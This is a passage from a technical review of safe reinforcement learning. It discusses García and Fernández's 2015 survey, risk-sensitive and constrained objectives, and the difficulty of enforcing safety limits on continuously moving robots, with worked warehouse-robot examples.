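Law also recognizes that constant caution can be harmful. If a cliff separates the agent from its food, a cautious agent may stay put and starve. She cites an experiment with yellow-eyed juncos, small birds that chose between three seeds for certain and an even chance of six or none. They preferred the certain option at 19°C, when three seeds were enough to live on, but gambled at 1°C, when three were too few. Law suggests that an agent's attitude to risk could similarly change with its circumstances, but her experiments kept w fixed.

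Gehring and Precup, in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, proposed a measure that doesn't need a model. Their agent prefers states where the effects of its actions are easy to predict, which they call controllable. It keeps a second table, C, and after each step moves the entry towards minus the size of the temporal-difference error d:

C(s, a) ← C(s, a) + α [ −|d| − C(s, a) ]

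The agent then picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + kC(s, a), where k is the weight on controllability. An action with large surprises gets a large negative C, so the agent tends to avoid it.

Once the Q-values are accurate, C is 0 for the steady route. It is −10 for the variable route because every trip there is 10 above or below the average. On the fast route, the error is 0.12 on 99% of trips and 11.88 on the rest, so C is only about −0.24. The robot keeps taking the ledge unless k is above 16.

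A robot that hasn't yet fallen gets even less warning. After repeated successful crossings, its Q-value for the ledge settles at 12, and both the errors and C approach zero. The ledge then looks as controllable as the steady route, and only a fall can change the estimate.

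## The 2015 survey by García and Fernández, and two disputes it exposed

When García and Fernández submitted their survey in December 2013, researchers had tried most of the approaches covered so far but had no agreed way to classify them. García and Fernández set out to provide one. They define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximize expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety limits or both, during learning, deployment or both.

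This definition covers both an investor who wants steady gains and an engineer who wants a helicopter not to crash. Taken literally, it is too narrow, because it requires the agent to maximize expected return and so excludes Heger's minimax agent, the first method the survey examines.

### Changed objectives and changed exploration

The survey's main division is between methods that change the agent's objective and methods that change how it explores. The first class contains worst-case criteria, risk-sensitive criteria such as exponential utility, constraints, and a few measures from finance. Methods in the second class use either outside knowledge (starting values, demonstrations or a teacher's advice) or a risk estimate that the agent learns.

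García and Fernández concede that methods that change the objective also change exploration, because an agent with a different objective tries different actions. For example, a minimax robot that always takes the action with the best value in its table gives up the variable route after one blocked corridor, whereas a Q-learning robot with the same rule for choosing actions may go back to it. García and Fernández therefore reserve the exploration class for methods that leave the objective unchanged.

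Some methods could still fit either class. A constrained agent maximizes expected return, as a standard agent does, but García and Fernández count the constraint as a change of objective. They also note that Gehring and Precup's preference for predictable states would become a constrained objective if the agent had to keep predictability above a set level rather than favor it.

The division also separates similar methods. The survey lists Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent can get back under constraints, and Hans and colleagues' backup policy under teacher advice, although both keep the agent away from places it can't safely leave. It lists Geibel and Wysotzki's constrained MDP under weighted sums of return and risk because their algorithm uses such a sum. Some later methods belong in both classes. For example, the agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*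 has a worst-case objective and defers to a mentor.

The taxonomy is probably more useful when read as two questions about every method: what counts as a good policy, and what may the agent try before it has found one? Many early papers answered only one.

### Which problems the methods could handle

García and Fernández also classify 30 methods by the problems on which researchers had tested them. The table gives the totals.

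| Class | Small, discrete states and actions | Large or continuous states only | Large or continuous states and actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed objective | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Changed exploration | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Both | 12 | 9 | 9 | 30 |

Only one of the ten methods that changed the objective handled large or continuous action spaces, compared with eight of the other twenty. All eight used demonstrations, a teacher or a policy supplied in advance, which gave the learner a workable action to start from.

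The gap is suggestive, but the numbers are small. If the nine methods in the third column were spread at random over the 30 entries, the changed-objective class would get one or none of them about 10% of the time. García and Fernández also chose which methods to include, and left out papers that only plan with known probabilities, such as Howard and Matheson's.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. The only changed-objective method in the third column is the variance cap of Tamar and colleagues, but in the investment test described earlier, their agent only made a small, discrete choice at each step: whether to buy a fixed amount of the risky asset. Without that entry, the column would have no changed-objective method. Conversely, the New York tax system counts as small and discrete, although it described each taxpayer with about 200 features.

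Of the 30 methods in the same list, 21 are model-free. García and Fernández regard this as a gap, since an agent with a model can predict the consequences of an action before taking it. But they also point out that an agent needs data to build the model, and that collecting this data aggressively can be catastrophic. Two of the six model-based methods avoid this by learning the model from a teacher's demonstrations.

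### Formulas to check against the originals

Several formulas in the survey contain errors that would matter to anyone implementing them. The most confusing is the sign of β in exponential utility. As noted earlier, the survey's definition reverses the sign for rewards, although the text below the formula is correct.

The mix-up probably comes from combining papers about rewards with papers about costs. A positive β gives large numbers more weight, which makes an agent cautious when the numbers are costs and risk-seeking when they are rewards. If a designer followed the survey's definition and set β to +0.5, the warehouse robot would value the variable route at 18.6, close to its best outcome of 20, and would always take it.

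The survey's formula for Geibel and Wysotzki's risk wrongly includes a discount factor, which could let an unsafe policy pass a safety limit. At γ = 0.9, discounting would reduce the risk of a crash that is certain to happen twenty steps ahead from 1 to 0.12, below the limit of 0.13 in Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world.

The missing subtraction in Gaskett's β-pessimistic update is just as serious. If the new evidence is always 8 and the learning rate is 0.5, the printed rule adds 4 to the entry on every visit, so the entry grows without limit. Anyone using the rule should check it against Gaskett's paper.

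The survey also reverses a definition in its account of work by Geramifard and colleagues. It describes a function called "safe" that is true when an action leads to a catastrophe, and then says that the agent carries out the actions it considers safe. None of these slips affects the classification, but the survey is more reliable as a guide to the literature than as a description of the algorithms.

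### A preference for unfamiliarity as the warning sign

García and Fernández favor a family of methods they helped build. They argue that a measure of risk should work in any dangerous task, and they give the example of measuring how well the agent knows its current state. Their own method, PI-SRL, uses this measure to decide when to ask a teacher for help. They also want risk detection to be automatic, which favors PI-SRL over methods in which a person decides when to interrupt.

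In their comparison, García and Fernández also list the drawback that agents of this kind detect danger only when it is immediate, and it may then be too late to react. They are less careful with one example, Clouse's gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. They include it among the general measures of knowledge, although they explain earlier in the survey why it is unreliable in mazes.

Because unfamiliarity uses no information about harm, nobody has to list the error states, and the same rule can work for a car, a helicopter or a company. But as with PI-SRL's risk function, a familiar state may still be right next to an error state. The measure works well only if the teacher's original behavior stays in safe states and leaves some room for error.

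García and Fernández suggest fixing this by combining two warnings. The agent would ask for help if its state were unfamiliar or if Geibel and Wysotzki's estimated probability of an error state exceeded a threshold. In the warehouse, unfamiliarity would stop the robot on its first approach to the ledge, and the risk estimate would stop it at the familiar square nearby. This design seems sensible, but the robot still needs data to estimate the risk. If the teacher always keeps it away from the edge, the robot never observes a fall and may go on estimating the risk as zero.

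### Is variability the same as danger?

García and Fernández argue that criteria based on variance or the worst outcome don't suit every dangerous task. Their evidence is Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world, where entering an error state ends the run without a penalty. They repeat the claims that a policy heading straight for the error states has no more variance than one heading for the goals, and that every policy has the same worst outcome.

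The worst outcome is the same under every policy because the agent can slip. Whichever direction it chooses, it may move in any of the other three instead, so an unlucky run can go straight from any square to the nearest error state, for a return of 0. A minimax agent therefore has no reason to prefer one policy to another.

The claim about variance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the usual criterion maximizes the mean minus k times the variance rather than minimizing variance alone. Returns in this grid lie between 0 and 1, so a policy with mean m has variance of at most m(1 − m). Suppose a policy that heads for the goals has a mean of 0.46 from some square, the average that Geibel and Wysotzki report for the best policy. Its variance is then at most 0.248, so its score is above 0 for any k below about 1.85. A policy that always earned 0 would score 0, so a moderately risk-averse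 agent would not choose it.

Penalizing variance can make this agent safer. Suppose a successful run returns 0.7 and a failed one returns 0. Raising the success rate from 85% to 95% cuts the variance from about 0.062 to 0.023, because fewer runs fail. The feed tank is a better example for the critics, because an overflow there doesn't change the return. Mihatsch and Neuneier's method therefore did not penalize overflows at any level of risk aversion.

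A defender of these criteria can reply that the rewards are at fault, since the designer could have included a penalty for overflowing. Geibel and Wysotzki's own method supports this reply, because it amounts to searching for the right penalty. In the grid world, they stopped at a weight of ξ = 0.64 on return. If the search with discounted risk stopped at the same weight, this corresponds to a penalty of 1/ξ, or about 1.6. With this penalty, heading for the error states would have a clearly negative mean.

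The penalty would not help the minimax agent. The worst run under every policy goes straight to the nearest error state, so the penalty lowers all the worst outcomes by the same amount.

The next table applies the main criteria to the three routes. A fall returns 0 in one column, as before, and −100 in the other. The risk-neutral robot takes the ledge in both cases and chooses another route only when the penalty for a fall exceeds 188.

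| Criterion | Choice if a fall returns 0 | Choice if a fall returns −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Fast | Fast |
| Worst outcome | Steady | Steady |
| α-value at 5% | Fast | Fast |
| Worst plausible model, after ten safe crossings | Variable | Variable |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.1 | Fast | Steady |
| Mean minus 0.05 times the variance | Fast | Steady |
| Extra weight on bad surprises, κ = 0.5 | Fast | Fast |
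| CVaR at 5% | Fast | Steady |
| EVaR at 5% | Steady | Steady |
| Limit of ω = 0.005 on the risk of a fall | Fast and variable, half each | Fast and variable, half each |

The results partly support the defenders. Under exponential utility, the variance penalty and CVaR, the robot avoids the ledge when the penalty for a fall is 100, so these criteria can make up for a penalty that is too small. A fall is still too rare to affect the α-value, and the robot with κ = 0.5 would avoid the ledge only if a fall returned less than about −124.

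The three criteria whose choice changes all switch to the steady route. An owner who wanted high average earnings and an undamaged robot would prefer the variable route, which is just as safe for the robot and earns 2 more on average. A criterion that penalizes spread or low returns rejects the variable route because of the blocked corridor. In the table, only the robust planner always chooses the variable route, and only because the robot has too little data about the ledge. A limit of ω = 0 would also lead to that route, whatever number the designer assigned to a fall.

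García and Fernández add that changing the objective distorts the Q-values, so the agent loses track of the true long-term value of its actions. This criticism fits Mihatsch and Neuneier's method, which stores a single adjusted value, but applies less well to Geibel and Wysotzki's, which keeps return and risk in separate tables and combines them only to choose actions.

A single counterexample is enough to show that the critics are right that variability and danger are different things, but it is less clear how often the difference matters. Testing this would require tasks whose error states were labeled independently of the rewards. Researchers could train variance-penalizing and risk-limiting agents to the same average return, count how often each kind entered an error state, and then repeat the test with penalties ten times too small and ten times too large. If the variance-penalizing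 agents did about as well as the risk-limiting ones throughout, putting harm into the rewards would be good enough for those tasks. The feed tank with an added penalty would have been an easy first test.

### Does a safer objective protect the learner?

García and Fernández observe that most papers with changed objectives sought a safe final policy rather than safe exploration during learning. They name Heger, Gaskett, and Mihatsch and Neuneier as examples. Of the ten changed-objective methods in their list, six simply take the action with the highest value. Three add ordinary random exploration, and only Moldovan and Abbeel's has an exploration bonus, which the agent pursues within its safety constraint.

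Their main argument is that an agent of this kind has to visit dangerous situations repeatedly before its estimates are good enough to avoid them. The fast route shows how expensive this can be. If the true probability of a fall is p and robots make n trips, the standard deviation of the estimated probability is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the typical error to be a fifth of p, this has to equal p/5, which gives

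n = 25(1 − p)/p

At p = 0.01, the robots need 2,475 trips, and about 25 of them are destroyed. The estimate is then within a fifth of the true value only about two-thirds of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 9,500 trips and destroys about 95 robots.

Rarer falls take more trips to measure, but the same precision requires about the same number of falls, so the number of destroyed robots hardly changes. At p = 0.001, reaching that precision takes 24,975 trips and still destroys about 25 robots.

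A learner doesn't always need this much precision. Heger's agent avoids the ledge after a single fall, and an estimate that is typically within 50% of the true value requires losing about four robots. Precision matters more when the agent has to use a risk limit well. Suppose ω is 0.005, or 0.5%, and the robot estimates the chance of a fall at 0.8% when it is really 1%. It will then cross the ledge on 62.5% of its trips instead of 50%, and its true risk will be 0.625%, a quarter above the limit.

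García and Fernández make an exception for constrained objectives, saying that such agents explore only among policies that meet the constraints. This is true of Moldovan and Abbeel's agent and of the 2025 method by Kitamura and colleagues, which starts from a known safe policy, but it is not true in general. Tamar and colleagues' agent receives a penalty only after its variance exceeds the cap, and Geibel and Wysotzki's limit applies to the finished policy. García and Fernández themselves note, as a drawback, that constrained methods don't prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

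The obvious reply to the sample-cost argument is that the failures don't have to be real. Geibel and Wysotzki designed their method to learn from simulated or actual experience, and a simulated robot can fall off the ledge 25 times without damaging a real one. A company may also have records of past accidents, as the tax department had records of past cases, or an engineer may already know which states to avoid.

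Each of these sources has its own weakness. García and Fernández warn that an agent trained heavily in a simulator tends to exploit the simulator's simplifications, so its behavior may not carry over to the real machine. If the simulator merely underestimated the chance of a fall, at 0.4% instead of 1%, a robot with a limit of 0.5% would cross the ledge on every trip, at twice the permitted risk.

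Past records contain only accidents that have already happened, and a careful operator's records may contain hardly any. Using knowledge from a related task raises a similar problem. García and Fernández point out that the agent must first learn that task, which it can't always do safely, and that the two tasks may be too different for the knowledge to be useful.

The reply is therefore strong when an accurate simulator or plenty of relevant records are available, but weak for a new machine in an unfamiliar place. A safer objective can help an agent make good use of information about failures, but it doesn't provide that information. The critics have the stronger case in this dispute, at least for agents that learn entirely on real equipment.

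García and Fernández's survey proposes a useful way to test the point, which is to compare two agents that use Geibel and Wysotzki's risk estimate. One would maximize expected return and use the estimate only to guide exploration, while the other would include the estimate in its objective. Researchers would need to count every failure from the first trial until both agents reached the same level of performance. They could also give some agents a risk estimate from a simulator whose failure rates were wrong by a known factor. If these agents rarely failed even when the rates were wrong by a factor of two or three, the reply would hold for most practical purposes.

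In 2015 there was no standard test for such comparisons, and García and Fernández thought the many definitions of risk made one difficult to design. In their 2022 review, Gu and colleagues listed several, including AI Safety Gridworlds and Safety Gym. Such benchmarks make agents easier to compare, provided researchers report accidents during training as well as final scores.

### Which categories lasted

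Tosatto's 2018 slides, *Risk Aware RL*, divide the field into the survey's two classes, with nearly the same subdivisions. Other surveys moved away from this division. Gu and colleagues treat safe reinforcement learning mainly as solving a constrained MDP, and so constraints, which García and Fernández had found hard to place, became central to the field.

Gu and colleagues group methods for finding a safe policy by technique. Primal-dual methods adjust the penalty for violating a constraint, as in the Lagrangian form of the problem, while trust-region methods limit how far the policy can change in one update. Other groups of methods use formal verification, Gaussian processes, or Lyapunov functions, which come from stability analysis in control theory. Worst-case criteria and teacher advice are not among these groups.

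They also describe three surveys that classify the field differently. Liu and colleagues (2021) distinguish constraints on the total or average cost of a run from constraints that apply at every step. Brunke and colleagues (2021), who approach the subject from control theory and robotics, distinguish soft, probabilistic and hard constraints. Kim and colleagues (2020) cover safe learning more broadly, including evolutionary methods and active learning, in which the learner chooses what to measure.

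Sorting constraints by type shows the designer what kind of guarantee a method gives. In one way this improves on García and Fernández, who put limits on average cost and limits at every step under one heading, although the two guarantees are very different. However, the type of constraint doesn't show when the guarantee begins. A limit at every step may apply only to the final policy, while a limit on the average may hold from the first run.

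Gu and colleagues come closer to the second dispute by asking how much training data an agent needs to find a safe policy, a question they say few studies have focused on. Even a good answer would leave out how many accidents happen during training. Two agents could both need 10,000 runs, but one could crash ten times and the other a thousand.

Researchers still study risk-sensitive and worst-case objectives, but they now often justify them as protection against a wrong model. In an example from the 2022 paper *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, agents were trained to balance a pole of one length on a cart and then tested on other lengths. The risk-neutral agent's performance dropped significantly. This is a reason to change the objective even if the agent did all its learning safely in a simulator.

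*Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) falls into the survey's category of worst cases under parameter uncertainty. It considers a finite list of possible transition models and shows that such lists can approximate some more complicated uncertainty sets. *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods* groups much of the earlier risk-sensitive work under exponential utility and mean-variance models, as García and Fernández did. It criticizes several other approaches because they store a value for every state, which limits the problems they can handle.

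In the survey, outside knowledge was a collection of practical techniques, such as copying a teacher or filling in a table of starting values. It is still used in recent theory, but often as an explicit assumption of a proof. Kitamura and colleagues assume a known safe policy, and Plaut and colleagues (2025) assume a mentor who answers questions. Stating these assumptions makes it easier to see what the guarantees require, since a reader can check whether a real robot would have such a policy or mentor.

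None of the later classifications that Gu and colleagues describe has a separate category for exploration guided by the agent's own risk estimate, but Moldovan and Abbeel's idea has remained distinct. Gu and colleagues list the ability to undo errors as one of five definitions of safety, and the 2026 work by Shinde and colleagues still requires the agent to be able to return, now when its movements are random.

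Methods for continuous actions took longer to develop. Gu and colleagues cite many studies that use tables of values or linear formulas to solve constrained MDPs. They describe constrained learning with neural networks for problems with many continuous dimensions as a relatively new area.

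## Why safety limits were harder to impose on robots that move continuously

The methods in the earlier sections mostly suit an agent that picks from a short list of actions, such as three routes or four directions. A robot arm with seven joints instead sets the torque (turning force) on each joint to any value within a range. The arm's state, made up of seven angles and seven speeds, is also continuous. *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (Kober, Bagnell and Peters, 2013) reports that most robots also work at a fixed rate of between 500 and 3,000 commands a second.

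### Too many actions to check

An agent with a finite set of actions can obey a safety limit by ruling out those that would break it. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) mention training a classifier on recorded data as one way to recognize unsafe actions, but add that this is considerably harder when there are infinitely many possible actions.

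The designer could make the list of actions finite by allowing only a few torque levels at each joint. *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) counts 3⁷ = 2,187 actions for a seven-joint arm with three levels per joint (full torque one way, none, or full torque the other way). With ten levels, there are 10⁷, or ten million. If the agent needs a microsecond to check each action, checking them all takes ten seconds. An arm that works at 1,000 commands a second needs a new command every millisecond, and it can't pause in the middle of a fast movement while the agent finishes checking.

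A coarse list of actions can also leave out every safe one. Ten evenly spaced torque levels from −1 to 1 include 0.11 and 0.33 but nothing in between. If only torques between 0.15 and 0.30 keep the arm clear of a person, the agent must rule out all ten levels.

Q-learning has the same difficulty, because its update takes the maximum over all actions in the next state. With continuous actions, finding that maximum requires solving an optimization problem, which Lillicrap and colleagues consider too slow to repeat at every step with a large neural network. They instead use a second network that outputs an action directly. The agent no longer has to search, but it also has no list of actions from which to remove unsafe ones.

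*Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL* (2017) keeps the discrete levels but has the agent choose one dimension at a time. For the arm, that means seven choices among ten torques, or 70 options instead of ten million. This makes the MDP more complex, because it needs extra states for partly chosen actions. Safety is also harder to check. A shoulder torque may be safe with one elbow torque and dangerous with another, so the agent can't judge it without considering what the elbow will do.

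### Too many states for a table or a linear program

Dividing each of an arm's fourteen state dimensions into ten levels gives 10¹⁴ states. An arm that visited 1,000 new states a second would need over 3,000 years to visit them all. Kober and colleagues describe a task in which an arm bats a ball attached to its paddle by an elastic string. The ball's position and velocity add six dimensions, raising the total to 10²⁰ states.

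The linear program for a constrained MDP has one variable for each state-action pair and one balance equation for each state. For the arm, the program would need 10²¹ variables and 10¹⁴ equations. Planning for the Mars rover took several seconds per step with only 5,000 squares.

Without a grid, the sums over states become integrals, and the program has infinitely many variables and balance equations. The safety limit is still a single inequality, but no computer can solve the full problem directly. The designer could describe the visit frequencies with a few hundred adjustable numbers and enforce the balance equations only at a sample of states, but the solution may then contain visit frequencies that no real policy could produce. For instance, if the sample omits the equation for the floor beside a ledge, the solution can include a route along the ledge but count no visits there, which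 would make the calculated risk lower than the robot's true risk.

Methods that count visits fail on continuous robots because such a robot practically never enters exactly the same state twice. Kober and colleagues note that a table-tennis robot can't even begin two trials from the same initial state. R-max, however, treats an action as known only after the agent has tried it often enough in the same state. Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement of returning to the home state has the same problem, so the designer has to replace the home state with a region and decide how large to make it.

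### Approximations without guarantees

Instead of a table, the agent can use an approximation, such as a neural network, that estimates values for states it hasn't visited. Each observation then changes the estimates for many states at once instead of a single table entry, so the step in the convergence proofs that shows errors shrink no longer holds.

A small example shows how the errors can grow. Suppose the agent has one adjustable number, w, and estimates the value of state A as w and of state B as 2w. The agent gets no reward for moving from A to B or for anything after that, so both true values are 0. With γ = 0.9, each update moves the estimate for A towards 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. A learning rate of 0.5 moves it halfway, so w becomes 1.4w. This also raises the estimate for B, which makes the next update larger. If the agent keeps learning from only this move, an initial w of 1 grows to about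 29 after ten updates.

Lillicrap and colleagues made learning with neural networks much more stable by reusing past observations in random order and letting the training targets change only slowly. Their agent learned more than 20 simulated tasks with the same settings, despite the loss of guarantees. But the results were not dependable. In a driving game, some training runs produced a policy that could complete a lap, while others never produced a sensible one.

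Safety depends more on the worst errors than on the average error. Suppose an agent estimates the crash risk of 1,000 actions and is right about 999 of them, but estimates zero risk for one action whose true risk is 50%. The average error is only 0.05 percentage points, but if that action also has the highest reward among those that look safe, the agent will choose it every time. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar criticism of later methods that use a learned estimate of cost to correct actions. One such method had no violations in tests after training, but a formal guarantee would have required a perfect estimate.

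Approximating values can also make the robot's behavior change abruptly. Kober and colleagues explain that a small change in the policy may cause a large change in the estimated values, which then causes a large change in the policy. A policy that kept the robot within a safety limit before an update may therefore fail to do so afterwards. This is one reason roboticists often preferred policy search, which adjusts the current policy a little at a time but usually finds only a local optimum.

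### Limits on averages and limits at every step

Many limits on robots apply at every moment. Zhao and colleagues give the examples of a car that must not hit another car and a robot that may let go of a glass only above a stable surface. A constrained MDP limits an expected total over time. This is enough for error states that end the run, but not for violations that leave the robot running, such as too much torque on a joint, because moderate values at other times can offset them.

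Suppose torque above 10 newton-meters damages a joint's gears, and each run has 100 steps. The table compares three policies. The first applies a steady 9 newton-meters. The second applies 5 until the last step, when it applies 40. The third has a 1% chance of applying 40 at each step and otherwise applies 5.

| Policy | Average torque over a run | Average at most 10 over the run? | Expected torque at most 10 at each step? | At most 10 at every step of every run? |
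|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One surge at the end | 5.35 | Yes | No | No |
| Surges at random | 5.35 | Yes | Yes | No |

A constrained MDP that limits average torque to 10 allows all three policies. Only the steady policy protects the gears, yet it comes closest to the limit. Limiting the expected torque at each step rules out the policy that surges at the end but not the third policy, which surges at random, even though 63% of its runs include at least one surge.

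The designer could instead assign a cost of 1 to every step above 10 newton-meters and limit the expected number of such steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this relates to the chance of any violation:

probability of at least one unsafe step ≤ expected number of unsafe steps

The two sides can differ widely. The policy with one surge at the end has one unsafe step per run and breaks the limit in every run. A policy that exceeds the limit at all 100 steps of one run in 100, and never in the others, also averages one unsafe step per run. To ensure that at most 1% of runs contain a violation, the designer can cap the average number of unsafe steps per run at 0.01. This cap is sufficient, but it also rules out the second policy, which meets the 1% target.

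With a limit of zero, the average constraint becomes a per-state constraint, because costs can't be negative, so a good run can't make up for a bad one. In practice, this constraint may be impossible to satisfy. For example, if the noise in the robot's movements is Gaussian, every policy has some chance of exceeding 10. Also, no number of runs without a violation can confirm that the risk is zero.

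Gu and colleagues found that most methods for constrained MDPs limit cumulative costs. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) aims to satisfy limits at every step, but only in expectation, because a learner without a model can only learn statistically which actions comply. Individual runs may therefore still break these limits.

The Lagrangian method also becomes harder to use. A limit on an average needs only one penalty weight, λ, but a limit at every state needs a weight for each state, and a continuous robot has infinitely many states. Zhao and colleagues describe work by Ma and colleagues (2021) that uses a neural network to estimate these weights. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

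### Stopping takes time

A robot that can't stop at once may already be bound to crash while it is still some way from the wall. If it travels at speed v and can brake at a rate of a, it needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 meters to stop from 2 m/s and 8 meters to stop from 4 m/s, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. To avoid hitting a wall, the robot must start braking at least that far from it.

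Checking only the next state doesn't prevent a robot from crashing. Suppose a robot is 1.5 meters from a wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s. Even with full braking, it hits the wall one second later at 1 m/s. At 1,000 commands a second, a one-step check detects no collision until the last of about a thousand steps. The robot was in what Hans and colleagues call a supercritical state from the start.

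A map that labels places as safe or unsafe isn't enough for a robot that moves continuously, because safety also depends on speed. A grid that includes speed can still be too coarse. For example, one cell might cover distances of 1 to 2 meters from a wall and speeds of 1 to 2 m/s toward it. A robot 2 meters away at 1 m/s can stop within half a meter, but the same robot 1 meter away at 2 m/s can't avoid the wall. A table with one entry per cell has to label both states safe or both unsafe.

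Grid worlds treat the low-level control of a robot's motion as already solved. Kober and colleagues point out that an action such as "move to the cell to the left" relies on a lower-level controller to accelerate, steer and stop the robot. This is sensible for a slow rover, but in their experience it severely limits what a robot can do in fast movements.

Delays add to the stopping distance. If the brakes respond a tenth of a second late, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels another 0.2 meters and needs 2.2 meters in total. A delay also breaks the Markov property, because the next state depends on earlier commands. The designer can restore the property by adding recent commands to the state, but three past commands for seven joints add 21 dimensions to the arm's original 14. Kober and colleagues also warn that temperature and wear change how a robot moves. If worn brakes slow the robot at only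 0.8 m/s², it needs 2.5 meters even without a delay, and a rule it learned with new brakes is no longer safe.

A safety margin helps only if the robot is moving slowly enough to stop within it. Dalal and colleagues steered a simulated spaceship along a corridor of width 1 and began correcting its actions 0.05 from each wall. With a deceleration of 1 in the same units, the spaceship can stop within that margin only at speeds below about 0.32. A larger margin allows higher speeds but leaves the robot less room to work in.

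### Penalties and simulators

Dalal and colleagues point out that an agent that learns from penalties must hit the wall often enough for the effect of the penalty to spread back to earlier decisions. Inertia increases the number of steps it must spread across. The robot that needs 2 meters to stop spends two seconds braking, or 2,000 steps at 1,000 commands a second. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 counts as only about 0.000002 when the robot should start to brake.

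The designer could choose a γ closer to 1 or let the agent decide less often. At ten decisions a second, braking takes 20 steps and discounting reduces the same penalty to about 818. But the robot then travels 0.2 meters between decisions, so its control is less precise.

Random exploration may take a robot towards a wall. Lillicrap and colleagues explore by adding noise to the agent's chosen actions. A heavy arm hardly responds to a push that reverses a moment later, so their noise tends to keep pushing in the same direction for a while. This makes exploration more efficient, but it can also carry a robot further into danger.

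Dalal and colleagues tested penalties on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent had to keep a ball near a target and inside a bounded region. In the other two, it had to steer a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. The agent received a penalty whenever the ball or spaceship came within a set margin of a boundary. The researchers tried six margins, with ten training runs each. At every margin, a significant share of the test episodes still ended in a violation. No margin worked best across the tasks, and on the spaceship tasks the agent did worse than it had without a penalty.

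These results show that penalties can fail even when the designer tunes the margin. They are weaker evidence that no penalty would work, because Dalal and colleagues used only one penalty size in each domain (equal to the reward for success) and were comparing penalties with their own method. However, they counted violations only in a test episode after each training episode, so the totals leave out any crashes during training.

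If the agent trains in a simulator, the violations do no damage, but the simulator's errors carry over to the real robot. Suppose the simulated brakes slow the robot at 1 m/s² and the real ones at 0.8 m/s². If the robot is moving at 2 m/s, a policy that starts braking 2 meters from the wall stops it just in time in simulation, but the real robot hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

Kober and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether small errors grow or die out. They grow in an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on a cart. If the pole's tilt doubles every fifth of a second without correction, an unmodeled tilt of 0.1° reaches 12.8° in 1.4 seconds. In a self-stabilizing system, small errors die out, so a policy learned in a simulator is more likely to work on the real robot.

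It is sometimes hard to tell in advance which kind of task a robot faces. In the ball-batting task, early simulations suggested that the contact between ball and paddle would be very hard to control. On the real robot, the elastic string kept pulling the ball back, and the task turned out to be easier than in the simulator. A simulator can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, though only excessive optimism puts the robot at risk of damage.

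### What control engineers could already do

It was still possible to control continuous robots safely. Engineers had long enforced limits on continuous systems when they had a model of the system and a bound on the disturbances it might meet.

One of their methods is reachability analysis. The engineer works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the controller cannot guarantee avoiding them. The robot is in such a state when its distance to the wall is less than v²/(2a). If slopes and bumps can reduce the braking by at most 0.2 m/s², the engineer sets a to 0.8 m/s² instead of 1, and the robot starts braking 2.5 meters from the wall.

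Another approach is model predictive control. At each step, the controller plans a short way ahead, requires every planned state to respect the limit, carries out the first command and then plans again. If every plan has to end with the robot at rest in a safe place, the controller can always finish the old plan when it can't find a new one. If there are disturbances, the plan also needs a margin large enough to absorb them.

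Predictive control and reachability analysis both impose limits at every step and account for inertia, without needing an agent to crash first. Predictive control also avoids listing all the states, since it plans only from the current one. Reachability analysis on a grid has to list them, and for the seven-joint arm it would again need 10¹⁴ cells.

Worst-case criteria also worked on a continuous robot when a model was available. In *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming*, Morimoto and Atkeson applied one to a simulated two-legged robot with ten state variables and four torques. Their method improves a single walking movement and approximates costs only near it, so it doesn't need a grid. The controller chooses torques to lower the cost, while an imaginary opponent, much like the one in exponential utility, chooses disturbances to raise it and is penalized for large ones.

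Morimoto and Atkeson then added friction to the joints without giving the controllers any information about it. At the lower level of friction, the robot could walk with any of the three controllers they compared. When they tripled the friction, it fell after 24 steps with the ordinary version of the method and after 49 with a hand-tuned controller. With the worst-case version, it was still walking after 1,000 steps, when they stopped the trial. Without added friction, the worst-case version used only about 9% more control effort than the ordinary version.

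The robot could then collect data on the friction without constantly falling over. Once the controller learned a correction to its model, the control effort dropped from 17.1 to 11.3. This is good evidence that robust control and learning can work together. However, the method started from a model and a hand-designed walk, and the experiment was a simulation. The objective also discouraged bad states without setting a hard limit on them.

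Engineers can manage continuous states and actions when they have a good model of the system, but a learner often lacks one. Kober and colleagues note that optimal control assumes perfect knowledge of the system, and that its strong guarantees often fail because the model and the computation are approximate. García and Fernández warn that errors in a learned model can have fatal consequences on a physical system.

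Even a simple braking test requires some prior knowledge. Suppose a robot that doesn't know how well it brakes drives at 2 m/s and starts braking 10 meters from a wall. The test is safe only if the robot can decelerate at 0.2 m/s² or more. At 0.5 m/s, 0.0125 m/s² would be enough. The robot can therefore start slowly and speed up as it learns, but it must assume from the start that its brakes work at all, and that they will work as well on the next patch of floor.

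Zhao and colleagues describe a similar trade-off among methods that keep a robot safe throughout training. Some keep the policy inside a set that the designer already knows to be safe, which requires knowing a lot about the environment. Others start from a safe policy and expand the safe set as they collect data, so they need less knowledge at the start but explore more cautiously.

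## What the first methods for continuous control had to assume

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) avoided choosing among infinitely many torques by having the agent choose from a short list of ready-made controllers. The agent picks a controller every second, and that controller continuously adjusts the motor's torque. The designer proves in advance that any sequence of choices is safe, even a random one, so an ordinary learning algorithm can explore freely.

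### Controllers that share one proof

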